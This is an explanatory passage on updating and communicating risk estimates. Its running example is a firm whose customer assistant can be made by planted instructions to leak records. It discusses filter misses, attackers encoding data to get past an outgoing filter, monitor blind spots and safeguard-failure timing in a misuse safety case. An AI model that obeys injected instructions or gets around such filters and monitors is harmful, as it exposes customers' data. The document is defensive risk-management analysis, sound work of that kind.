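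With so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A risk model that assumed a tenfold increase from mid-2025 AI would be hard to defend after this trial, but the result is consistent with a doubling or no effect. However, the AI group got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for a typical task is a 1.4-fold increase in success, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

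*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based biology tasks, where AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The people and tasks differed, but the contrast is a reason not to convert test scores directly into estimates of real-world success. Neither trial shows what effect the far more capable models of late 2026 would have, or how a determined group with money and time would fare. Trials of novice hackers have the same limits, and no trial of this kind can measure how many people would attempt an attack.

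Sensitivity analysis needs no new data. The firm changes one input at a time and sees how much the estimate changes. If the filter misses 2% of exports instead of 10%, the estimate falls from 0.106 to about 0.026 disasters a year, and at 30% it rises to about 0.31. Tripling the risk assigned to the five sessions that opened hundreds of files raises the original estimate only to 0.116, so the firm should test the filter first. However, changing inputs one at a time misses the effect of errors that occur together, and a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs to consider. An estimate that barely changes may also be wrong, because changing the inputs can't reveal a route that the model omits.

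The firm could also ask a second team to build a model without seeing the first. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models with different assumptions should raise confidence, and that two models may disagree about total damage yet rank the defences the same way. A shared ranking would be enough to choose a defence, but not to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

As with monitors, agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share sources. Averaging two equally uncertain estimates halves the variance if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 10% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The errors of two teams that read the same industry reports and consult the same few experts could easily be that closely correlated.

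Disagreement between estimates can be more informative than agreement. In the worm study, the factor-by-factor model gave a much lower figure for the extra damage from AI than the experts gave when asked directly. The model counted only the first major worm, which may explain part of the gap, and researchers can now examine that assumption.

Jackson and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from weather forecasting, where statisticians combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Those weights come from a long record of forecasts and outcomes. No such record exists for an event that has never happened, so the analyst would have to choose the weights by judgement.

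## Deciding when to revise an estimate and when to act

The firm's software could recalculate the leak estimate every morning, but only people can reconsider the assumptions behind it, and that takes time. The firm therefore needs rules for when to review the estimate and how high it must be before the firm pays for more protection.

### Calendars, triggers and a register of assumptions

A firm can review an estimate on fixed dates or whenever a revision trigger, a condition set in advance, is met. With yearly reviews, a change that comes at a random time goes unexamined for six months on average. If new permissions doubled the leak rate from 2.4 to 4.8 a year, the firm would have about 1.2 extra leaks in those six months. At an average of $460,000 each, they would cost roughly $550,000. Making any new permission a revision trigger would avoid most of that delay.

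Participants in the 2026 workshop of 22 experts generally preferred triggers to a calendar alone, according to Jackson and colleagues. They suggested four:

- the release of a significantly more capable model
- a report of a new kind of attack campaign
- the results of a new capability evaluation
- evidence that a core assumption no longer holds

Revising an estimate only on a fixed schedule can leave it out of date when conditions change quickly and waste effort when they don't. The participants did not agree on how often to update. They also left open what would count as adequate validation for a model of events that have never happened, so there is no agreed way to tell whether a revision has improved such a model.

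A trigger works only if somebody anticipated the change and notices it when it happens. A condition such as "significantly more capable" also needs a definition, such as a score on a named test, or people will argue about whether it applies. Ten small changes may together double a risk even though none is large enough to trigger a review. Occasional scheduled reviews can catch such gradual changes, so the firm should use them as well as triggers.

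Participants also recommended a register that lists the assumption behind each number, the evidence for that assumption and how confident the modellers are. When something changes, the firm can look up which numbers it affects.

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm notices half of all leaks | Guess | Low | A staged test, or a leak that an outsider finds first |
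| The outgoing filter misses one export in ten | Guess | Low | A filter update, or any export that gets through |
| One attempt in several thousand succeeds | Corrected alert counts and the experts' leak rate | Low | A new model behind the assistant |
| A leak costs $460,000 on average | Experts' range and one leak | Moderate | New permissions, or a final bill for a leak |

### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

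Some triggers depend on counts, which vary by chance. Suppose the firm tests every week whether attacks have risen, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. If nothing changes and the weekly results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

The firm should expect two or three false alarms a year, and staff who investigate them may start to ignore the test.

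The chance of a false positive is lower when each check reuses the earlier data, because successive results are then similar. In a simulated school trial, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) checked the accumulating data 100 times at the usual 5% level and found a false positive rate of 37.6%. With more checks, the rate can still approach 100%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains that a tester who keeps collecting data until a result is significant will, in theory, always get one eventually.

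The gamma-Poisson estimate depends only on how many leaks the firm noticed and how long it watched, so checking often does not distort it. Frequent checking causes false alarms when the firm treats the first unusual result as proof of a change.

### A score that the firm can check every week

Statisticians call a method anytime-valid if its error guarantee holds however often people check the data and whenever they stop. One such method keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. The firm could apply it to sessions in which a planted instruction made the assistant open files it had no reason to open. About two of these sessions occur each week, and the firm wants to know if the rate rises to three.

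1. The score starts at 1.
2. Each week, the firm divides the probability of that week's count at a rate of three by its probability at a rate of two. For *k* sessions, this ratio is 1.5^k ÷ e.
3. It multiplies the score by the ratio.
4. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

Five sessions in the first week would raise the score to 2.8, four in the second would raise it to 5.2, and two in the third would lower it to 4.3. If the true rate stays at two or below, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Ville's inequality guarantees this, because a score that does not grow on average can seldom reach 20 times its starting value. The limit of 20 is 1 divided by the permitted 5%.

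The drawback is that the score can be slow to raise an alarm. If the rate rises to three a week as soon as the firm starts keeping the score, the alarm comes after about 16 weeks on average. A simple rule that raises an alarm in any week with five or more sessions would take between five and six weeks, but it would have a 5% chance of a false alarm every week. The score detects larger changes faster, and if the rate doubled to four a week, it would typically reach 20 in under six weeks.

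The score also falls while nothing changes. After a normal year it would typically be about 0.00005, so a later rise to three sessions a week would take more than a year to trigger an alarm. The firm could restart the score at each annual review, but the limit on the chance of a false alarm would then be 5% per year instead of 5% in total. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) gives another solution, designed for monitoring a model's calibration, which combines scores that start at every possible date, with weights that add up to one. Later scores have smaller weights, so they need stronger evidence to trigger an alarm. In Farran's tests, this method detected changes about as reliably as the best alternatives, but took much longer when a change affected only part of the data.

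Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, measured the delay for a language model that answers questions. Their method calculates an upper bound on the error rate before release. After release, it updates a lower bound on the average error rate so far, which is calculated to hold at every check. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance. Another model labels most of the answers to save human effort, and a few human labels correct its bias.

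The researchers introduced harder questions at step 200. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280, but the alarm came at about step 500, or at about step 530 with human labels alone. Some of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since release, because earlier low error rates offset a recent rise.

The efficiency that anytime-valid methods lose depends on how they are compared with fixed tests. In the simulated trial, with 200 pupils in each group, they detected a real effect 17% to 21% of the time, compared with 52% for a single test planned for that size. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) nevertheless calls it a myth that sequential methods are less effective than fixed ones. A sequential test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong, so it may need less data on average even if it is less likely to detect an effect at any given sample size. That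 saving matters for an experiment with an end date, but for a firm that monitors indefinitely, the main effect is later detection.

No test can make up for a lack of events. If noticed leaks doubled from 1.2 to 2.4 a year, the same kind of score would take about seven years to raise an alarm. The firm should therefore base statistical triggers on frequent signals and review its estimate after each confirmed leak. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) extends these methods to event counts whose rate changes over time, which suits data on attacks. But according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), nobody had yet applied anytime-valid methods to assessing evidence for governance.

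### A rule for acting before risk reaches a limit

A delayed alarm may still come in time if the harm takes a while to develop. Researchers from Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations build a plan around such a delay in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help inexperienced people cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. The claim is that the assistant will not increase expected harm by more than a threshold, T, which a developer might state in deaths or dollars a year.

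Before release, the developer pays a team of testers to try to get around the safeguards and records how long they take to get a given amount of help. It runs a separate test to estimate how much time account bans would add. The developer then uses an uplift model to estimate risk from the attackers' extra effort. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a successful attempt causes.

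To illustrate the model, suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack, and each success does $10 million of damage. Half give up after four weeks and half after 12. Getting past the safeguards takes eight weeks, so the more persistent group has only four weeks left to benefit from the AI.

| | Success rate of those who stop at 4 weeks | Success rate of those who stop at 12 weeks | Expected damage a year |
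|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.4% | $2 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | $30 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 1% | $5 million |

With safeguards, the assistant adds $3 million a year. The developer could release it if T were $4 million, but not if T were $2 million.

Testing continues after release, because many more people can then look for weaknesses and share them. The testers also search for methods that others have published or are selling. If the latest results imply that risk will exceed T, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. The developer must therefore act on a forecast, before the risk reaches T.

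To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. Risk took three months to pass T because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. The developer has to notice the failure and respond to it within those three months. If it needs a month to respond, it has two months to notice, so a monitor with a 16-week delay would be too slow.

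The simulation assumes that news of the failure does not attract more attackers. If it did, risk would reach T sooner. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They suggest erring on the side of caution, but warn that overly cautious evaluations would "cry wolf" and burden companies. They acknowledge that their approach does not work for harms that take only a few days.

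The firm's leaks are in that category, since a planted instruction can succeed in a single conversation. If the outgoing filter fails and leaks rise to 24 a year, waiting a month to act would allow two leaks. The firm needs an automatic response, such as cutting off the assistant's access to customer records whenever the filter stops working.

### When a new estimate changes the decision

Most of the firm's decisions are about money. Suppose that requiring human approval for any message that contains customer records costs $300,000 a year and halves the number of leaks. This control halves the expected annual loss, so it pays for itself when the loss without it would exceed $600,000.

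Before the firm confirmed its first leak, it expected to lose $0.95 million a year, and the control would have saved about $175,000 more than it cost. Afterwards, the firm expected to lose $1.1 million a year, and the net saving rose to about $250,000. The firm should buy the control in either case, so the update made the estimate more accurate without changing the decision.

Further evidence about the leak rate is worth paying for only if it might change what the firm does. At $460,000 a leak, the control breaks even at about 1.3 leaks a year. The firm estimates a 22% chance that the true rate is lower, in which case the control would lose money. If the firm knew the exact rate, it could skip the control in those cases. Weighted by probability, the avoided losses come to about $21,500 a year, which is the most that any evidence about the leak rate is worth for this decision.

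The evidence the firm can get is worth much less. Another six months without a noticed leak would reduce the mean rate to 2.0 and the expected loss to $920,000, still well above $600,000. Bringing the mean below 1.3 would take more than two years without a noticed leak. Delaying the control for six months would give up about $125,000 in expected net savings.

If the control cost $500,000, the expected loss would have to exceed $1 million to justify buying it. The firm would then have rejected the control at an expected loss of $0.95 million and bought it at $1.1 million, so the same update would have changed the decision. Knowing the exact leak rate would be worth about $95,000 a year, because the estimate would be much closer to the $1 million threshold.

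It may also be more useful for the firm to investigate how well the control works. At an expected loss of $1.1 million, the $300,000 control pays for itself only if it prevents at least 27% of leaks. The 50% figure may be the supplier's claim, and the firm could test it in weeks with staged attacks. Monitoring would still be useful because it also helps the firm stop leaks in progress and notice when the system has changed.

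### Why a limit on catastrophe may need an upper bound

Expected loss is a reasonable guide for losses the firm can survive, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out over many decisions. Relying on this cancellation does not work for a loss that would bankrupt the firm.

Suppose the firm's owners will accept at most a 20% chance a year of losing the entire customer database. The firm's score for near misses was 0.106 expected losses a year, or a probability of about 10%, which is under the limit. But that score comes mostly from one blocked export, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7 such exports a year. At that rate, the chance of losing the database would be about 38%, almost twice the limit.

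Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting or enforcing a risk threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds, while lower bounds may be enough for choosing which protections to fund first. If a model omits scenarios, a total just below the limit is weak evidence that the true risk is acceptable. In the misuse safety case, the threshold T applies to expected harm, but the developer chooses cautious inputs, so the result is meant to be an upper bound on expected harm.

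When a decision depends on an upper bound, evidence can change it without changing the central estimate. If the firm saw one blocked export a year for five years, its central estimate would still be about 10%, but the upper bound would fall to about 19% and the assistant would pass. Improving the filter would be faster, because reducing the share of exports it misses from 10% to 2% would immediately lower the upper bound to about 10%. The drawback of using an upper bound is that a new system may fail simply because nobody has monitored it for long. The owners have to decide whether the protection justifies rejecting some safe systems.

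### What AI developers commit to

Large AI developers publish frameworks that describe how they will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

Ten of the 12 frameworks scored 10% or less on having a way to add newly discovered risks to their risk models. Meta's scored highest, at 75%, because it commits to designing new tests for new threat scenarios. However, its process starts only when a model could carry out a whole scenario, so a model that made one difficult step much easier might not trigger it. Ten frameworks also scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled.

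Some frameworks already use both schedules and triggers to decide when to test models. Naver's requires an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, and Anthropic's used both time and the amount of computing power. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored 10% or less on setting any regular schedule. Commitments to check whether safeguards still work were even weaker, with a best score of 43%.

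These scores measure what companies promise in one document, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues also work for SaferAI, which helped write one of the frameworks and develop the standard they used. But readers can check the finding about feedback against the published documents, and it is consistent with the lack of agreed methods identified at the workshop.

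Companies also revise their frameworks. Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026, after the scoring ended, so its scores do not reflect that version. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. They also report that xAI's final framework left out specific capability thresholds that its draft had included. Unless companies publish change logs with reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

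The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to update their threat models with threat intelligence, capability assessments, security research and incident reports. It also recommends tracking detection accuracy and the success rate of interventions after release. The firm does something similar with its alerts. The Forum does not specify how much any of these findings should change an estimate.

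### Reporting laws as a source of evidence

Incident reports help revise estimates only if companies file them, and several governments now require companies to do so. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois that include incident reporting. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), California's SB 53 has required reports within 15 days since January 2026, and New York's law will require them within 72 hours from January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

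The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies that sign its Code of Practice agree to file a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

These reports will contain little about ordinary leaks because California's law focuses on catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law can also miss serious incidents: Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that it did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. State senator Scott Wiener called it a mistake to have adopted this narrower law after the governor vetoed an earlier bill.

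The number of reports may rise in 2027 only because more companies have to file them, so analysts should not treat the first year's increase as a sign of greater danger. Even with a legal duty to report, a company can report only what it notices, and it may fear being sued over what it discloses. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and a neutral body to collect reports, similar to the one NASA runs for aviation. That body could also collect reports of near misses, which would be more useful for revising estimates than a handful of disasters.

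## Telling decision-makers how uncertain an estimate is

The firm's directors will read a few sentences about the leak estimate and perhaps look at a chart, but they will not read the gamma distribution behind it. The wording and layout affect how likely they think a leak is and how much they trust the estimate.

### How people read "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, attaches probabilities to seven phrases. For example, "very likely" means more than 90%, and "very unlikely" means less than 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether people read the phrases that way. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the writers had in mind. One group saw only the words, while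 a second could open the IPCC's table of meanings at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

When the sentences contained no numbers, 53% of the volunteers' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's ranges. Adding the numbers cut this to 41%. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33% without the numbers and 17% with them, which is still too high. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Those who saw the narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges themselves, so people notice how precise a statement is.

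Most of the misreadings were too close to 50%, and people in other countries make the same error. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the phrases as less extreme than the IPCC intended. Printing the range beside the phrase brought their readings closer to the official meaning and made them more similar across languages.

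A table of definitions at the back of a report helps much less, partly because few people look at it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that people in one of the climate surveys opened the table about one time in eight. Their own experiment used sentences from US intelligence reports, where "likely" means 55% to 80%. They asked 924 people what range each phrase implied and measured how much that range overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% for words alone and 66% when the official range followed in brackets.

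Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected to the scoring because someone who took "likely" to mean 60% to 75% would score only 60%, even though that whole range lies inside the official one. When they rescored the answers without this penalty, the overlap was 51% for words alone, 60% with a link to the table and 82% with brackets. The scoring method changes how well people seem to understand the words, but brackets add more than 30 percentage points under both methods.

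These experiments partly test whether people can repeat a number in front of them, and they do not show that the number leads to better decisions. But without the number, many people badly misread the words, and adding it to a sentence takes almost no effort.

Official scales also use different words for the same probability. An 83% chance of a leak is "very likely" on the US intelligence scale, but only "likely" on the scales of the IPCC, NATO and the European Food Safety Authority. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares these scales. Before the firm confirmed its leak, the experts' estimate gave a 75% chance of at least one leak in a year. The rise to 83% would change the word on the US scale but not on the other three.

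Verbal descriptions of probability are least useful for rare disasters. The IPCC's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it does not distinguish a chance of one in 200 from one in 200,000. The US scale has no phrase for probabilities that low.

### Probability and confidence

An estimated 83% chance may be based on decades of records or on a few people's guesses, and a decision-maker needs to know which. The IPCC and US intelligence agencies both distinguish the probability of an event from confidence in the evidence.

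*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how IPCC authors should report uncertainty. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to judge a level of confidence, from very low to very high, which is not a probability. They normally state the probability of an event only when confidence is high or very high. With weaker evidence, they may give only an order of magnitude or say whether something will rise or fall. "About as likely as not" means a probability between 33% and 66%, and authors must not use it to mean that nobody knows.

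A scientific panel can decline to give a number when the evidence is weak. A firm that has to decide this year whether to pay for a control still needs one, along with a plain statement that the evidence is weak.

The US rules come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Directive 203. Analysts who use probability words must choose from seven bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They must also explain how confident they are in the basis for a judgement, which may depend on the quantity and quality of their sources and how well they understand the topic. They may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, so an analyst could write, "A leak in the next 12 months is very likely (about 83%). The evidence for this estimate is limited."

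The rule has not ended the confusion. A 2019 National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI released in 2024, reports that the directive left confidence levels undefined, that agencies disagreed about the criteria for them, and that most analyses seemed to default to "moderate". The paper also argues that probability and confidence are distinct but related. According to the paper, it is nonsensical to call an invasion almost certain while expressing low confidence in that judgement, because anyone that unsure of their evidence should not be almost certain.

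Merging likelihood and confidence can make weak evidence sound like low risk. The firm puts the chance of losing its whole customer database at about 10% a year, based mostly on one blocked export. A director who hears "unlikely, low confidence" may assume the chance is below 10%. But the evidence is also compatible with a chance of 38%, so its weakness is a reason to widen the range rather than lower the estimate.

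A firm can also be more confident in some of a model's estimates than in others. After one confirmed leak, the firm's three earlier priors, worth three months, one year and ten years of imagined records, give an 81%, 83% and 86% chance of at least one leak next year. These are close, so the firm can be fairly confident that a leak is probable, provided that leaks are independent and the assistant does not change. It should be much less confident about the expected loss, which depends on one bill and the experts' opinion about expensive leaks.

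Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) propose replacing the word "confidence" with three separate points: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. In their first survey experiment, each had a distinct influence on national security professionals. The third is the most useful for deciding whether to wait. If the firm notices no leak in the next six months, its 83% estimate will fall to 78%, and if it notices two, the estimate will rise to 92%. The chance of losing at least one laptop is similar, at about 86%, but hardly anything the firm could see in six months would change it.

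### How wording affects trust

Some loss of trust is appropriate when an estimate has a wide interval, because people should rely less on a figure with weak evidence behind it. Analysts may worry that the interval will make them look incompetent and be tempted to obscure it with vague language.

A range such as "0.65 to 5.0 leaks a year" shows how wrong the central figure could be. The phrase "there is considerable uncertainty" could mean an error of 10% or a factor of ten, so a director can't plan around it.

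Wording can also affect how well supported a forecast seems, even when readers infer about the same probability. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 UK residents read a climate forecast described either as "unlikely" or as "a small possibility". They took both to mean roughly 20%, but 48% thought that a scientist who said "unlikely" disagreed with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". When asked to choose a sea-level rise that fitted the phrase, 60% of those given "unlikely" chose one that no climate model had predicted, compared with 11% of those given "a small possibility".

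In another of these experiments, with 802 people, participants inferred more scientific agreement from a range of 10–33% than from the word "unlikely". The wording made no clear difference to how concerned they were. The firm should therefore tell its directors that there is "about a 10% chance" of losing the database, which draws attention to the possibility, because calling the loss "unlikely" would draw attention away from it.

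Stating a probability as a number instead of in words can raise or lower a forecaster's credibility. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that numbers raised credibility when a low-probability forecast turned out to be wrong, lowered it when such a forecast was right, and made no difference for high-probability forecasts. They also found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. An analyst who wants the directors to buy a control should therefore recommend it explicitly and use the number only to describe the risk.

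Numbers can also look more precise than they are, as critics of expert estimates complain. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) quote a US Defense Intelligence Agency memorandum that rejects percentages for expressing likelihood. False precision is a good objection to "82.8%", but rounding the figure and stating its basis, as in "about 83%, based mainly on expert judgement", weakens the objection.

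### Matching the format to the decision

The firm can present the same estimate in several ways, each useful for a different decision.

| Format | The firm's result | Decision it supports | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured grid | "High" | Which of many threats to examine first | Everything in one cell is equally risky |
| Single number | $1.1 million expected loss | Whether a control is worth its price | A typical year will cost $1.1 million |
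| Interval | 0.65 to 5.0 leaks a year | Whether to gather more evidence or plan for a worse case | Next year's count will fall in this range |
| Loss curve | 35% chance of losing more than $1 million | How much cash or insurance to hold | The far end is as reliable as the middle |

The grid discards most of the information in the estimate, so it is suitable only for a first sort. The interval needs a careful label because 0.65 to 5.0 is a range for the underlying leak rate, which the firm doesn't know. The number of leaks next year also varies by chance, with a 17% chance of none and about a 5% chance of seven or more, so neither result alone would prove the estimate wrong.

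The same applies to financial losses. The firm's 90% interval for its average annual loss is about $0.2 million to $2.8 million, but the loss in any one year could easily be zero or $4 million. A loss curve shows this spread by giving the chance that next year's total loss will exceed each amount.

| Total loss next year | Chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|
| $0 | 83% |
| $100,000 | 78% |
| $500,000 | 54% |
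| $1 million | 35% |
| $2 million | 17% |
| $4 million | 5% |

If the firm sets aside $2 million, there is a 17% chance it will not be enough. Neither the expected loss nor the grid can give this probability. The bottom rows are the least reliable because they depend on the assumed shape of the cost distribution, and recorded cyber losses have far heavier tails than the firm's curve.

A loss curve does not show the average directly, so the firm should mark the average, $1.1 million, on it. The firm can also print a few points from the curve in a table so that nobody has to read values off the axes.

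### The firm's report to its directors

Directive 203 requires analysts to explain how a judgement differs from the previous one and, where appropriate, to name evidence that would change it again. The firm's report below does both. It covers the case in which the firm confirmed one leak in six months.

> Planted instructions could make the customer assistant leak customer records. This estimate covers the next 12 months and assumes that the assistant's model and permissions stay the same. There is about an 83% chance of at least one leak. The central estimate is 2.4 leaks a year, with a 90% interval for the underlying rate from 0.65 to 5.0. The expected loss is about $1.1 million, with about a 5% chance of losing more than $4 million. The evidence is limited. Expert judgement has four-fifths of the weight in the leak rate, and six months of monitoring has the rest. The loss figure is less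 certain than the leak rate because only one leak has a known cost. Six months ago, the estimate was 2.0 leaks a year and an expected loss of $1.2 million. The leak rate rose because the firm confirmed a leak, but the expected loss fell slightly because that leak cost $100,000, much less than the experts' average. The firm assumes that it notices half of all leaks, which is a guess. If it notices 90%, the estimate would be 2.1 leaks a year, and if it notices 25%, about 2.7. There is a 42% chance that at least one other leak went unnoticed in the past six months. If the firm notices no leaks in the next six months, the estimate will fall to 2.0 leaks a year and about $0.9 million. If further bills for the known leak are likely, the expected loss is already nearer $1.5 million. Giving the assistant access to payment details would roughly double the expected loss. A new model, new permissions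 or a failed filter will require a new estimate. The loss figure is a central estimate for this threat and a lower bound for all losses involving the assistant.

The same finding in the format that many organisations use would be:

> Risk of customer-record leaks through the assistant: high.

The directors could not use the second version to decide whether a $300,000 control is worth buying, because "high" is not a dollar amount. They could not see that leaks now look more frequent but less expensive, since the rating was probably "high" six months ago too. They also could not check the rating at the end of the year. They could check the full version, but the firm should score its forecasts against the leaks it notices. The chance of noticing at least one in the next 12 months is 64%, not 83%.

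Busy directors may read only the first two paragraphs of the longer version, so the probability and the loss come first, and the reasons for doubting them come immediately afterwards instead of in an appendix.

### Reporting disagreement

Suppose two teams at the firm build separate models. The first team expects 0.8 leaks a year because it thinks the outgoing filter stops almost everything. The second team expects 4 because it thinks attackers will learn to encode the data. The average is 2.4, which neither team believes.

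Averaging the rates can also distort the probability of a leak. The average, 2.4 leaks a year, implies a 91% chance of at least one leak in a year if the rate is steady. The first team's rate implies 55% and the second team's 98%. If the two teams are equally credible, the combined probability should be the average of 55% and 98%, about 77%.

The disagreement also affects the decision. At $460,000 a leak, the $300,000 control that halves the number of leaks would save $184,000 a year if the first team is right and $920,000 if the second is. If the directors have to decide today, they should buy the control, because its average saving of $552,000 exceeds its price. But they should also know that the purchase would be a mistake if the first team is right. Finding out which team is right would be worth up to $58,000 a year for this decision, and staged exports with encoded data might settle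 the question for less.

The firm should therefore report both estimates, how many people support each, why they differ and what test could decide between them. It can also give a combined figure, as long as it shows the two originals beside it. Directive 203 likewise requires analysts to point out significant differences in judgement to their readers. Murray and colleagues keep their experts' disagreement in the combined distribution of risk, but quoting only the mean hides it.

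Disagreement within a group can disappear before anyone reports it. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own assessments before any discussion. Jackson and colleagues observe that studies of catastrophic AI risk usually leave uncertainty implicit in a narrative or a set of scenarios, and warn that models with different structures are hard to compare. The firm can make its two teams' estimates easier to compare by asking both teams the same question before they start work, such as how many leaks to expect in the next 12 months.

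### Labelling bounds and central estimates

The $1.1 million figure is the mean of the firm's distribution for leaks caused by planted instructions. It is probably also a lower bound for everything that could go wrong with the assistant, because it leaves out every other threat. The label should therefore state both the type of figure and what it covers.

"Central" is also ambiguous when costs are skewed. The median cost of the next leak is about $250,000 and the mean is about $460,000. The mean is the right figure for budgeting over many leaks, but the median is a better guide to what the next one will cost. If either is called "the typical cost", readers may use it for the wrong purpose.

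Upper bounds need the most explanation. If the model is right, next year's losses have a 5% chance of exceeding the $4 million upper bound in the firm's report. The firm could lose more than that, since a leak of every customer record that the assistant can read would cost $10 million. But someone who sees "upper bound: $4 million" may reasonably assume that a $10 million loss is impossible. Writing "5% chance of exceeding $4 million" instead avoids this misunderstanding.

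If a figure is deliberately cautious, the report should say so and give the central estimate too. Otherwise someone may add a safety margin to a number that already has one, or compare one threat's cautious figure with another's central estimate and deal with the wrong threat first.

### What to keep from attackers

An account of what monitoring misses would also interest an attacker, but the firm can usually tell its directors how large a blind spot is without revealing where it is. Directors can judge the estimate if they know that the firm probably notices about half of all leaks. They can set a budget without knowing that the monitor does not scan attached spreadsheets, a detail that would help an attacker choose a file type.

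The same reasoning applies to the alert thresholds, the wording of test attacks that succeeded, the number of records an account can open before someone investigates, and anything that identifies the decoy records. A report can describe a filter failure once the firm has repaired it, but attackers could exploit the failure if the report describes it earlier.

Secrecy can also conceal poor work, because outsiders cannot tell whether an estimate with no visible evidence rests on a thorough test or on nothing. Jackson and colleagues call for tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. At the firm, the security team and an independent reviewer could see everything, the directors the full report above, and customers a shorter summary. Any version that omits details should say so and state who has checked them.

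All versions should give the same estimate. If the public summary has a lower figure than the directors' report, the firm is misleading its customers rather than protecting its defences. If a number is too sensitive to publish exactly, the firm can round it or give a wider range that still contains it.
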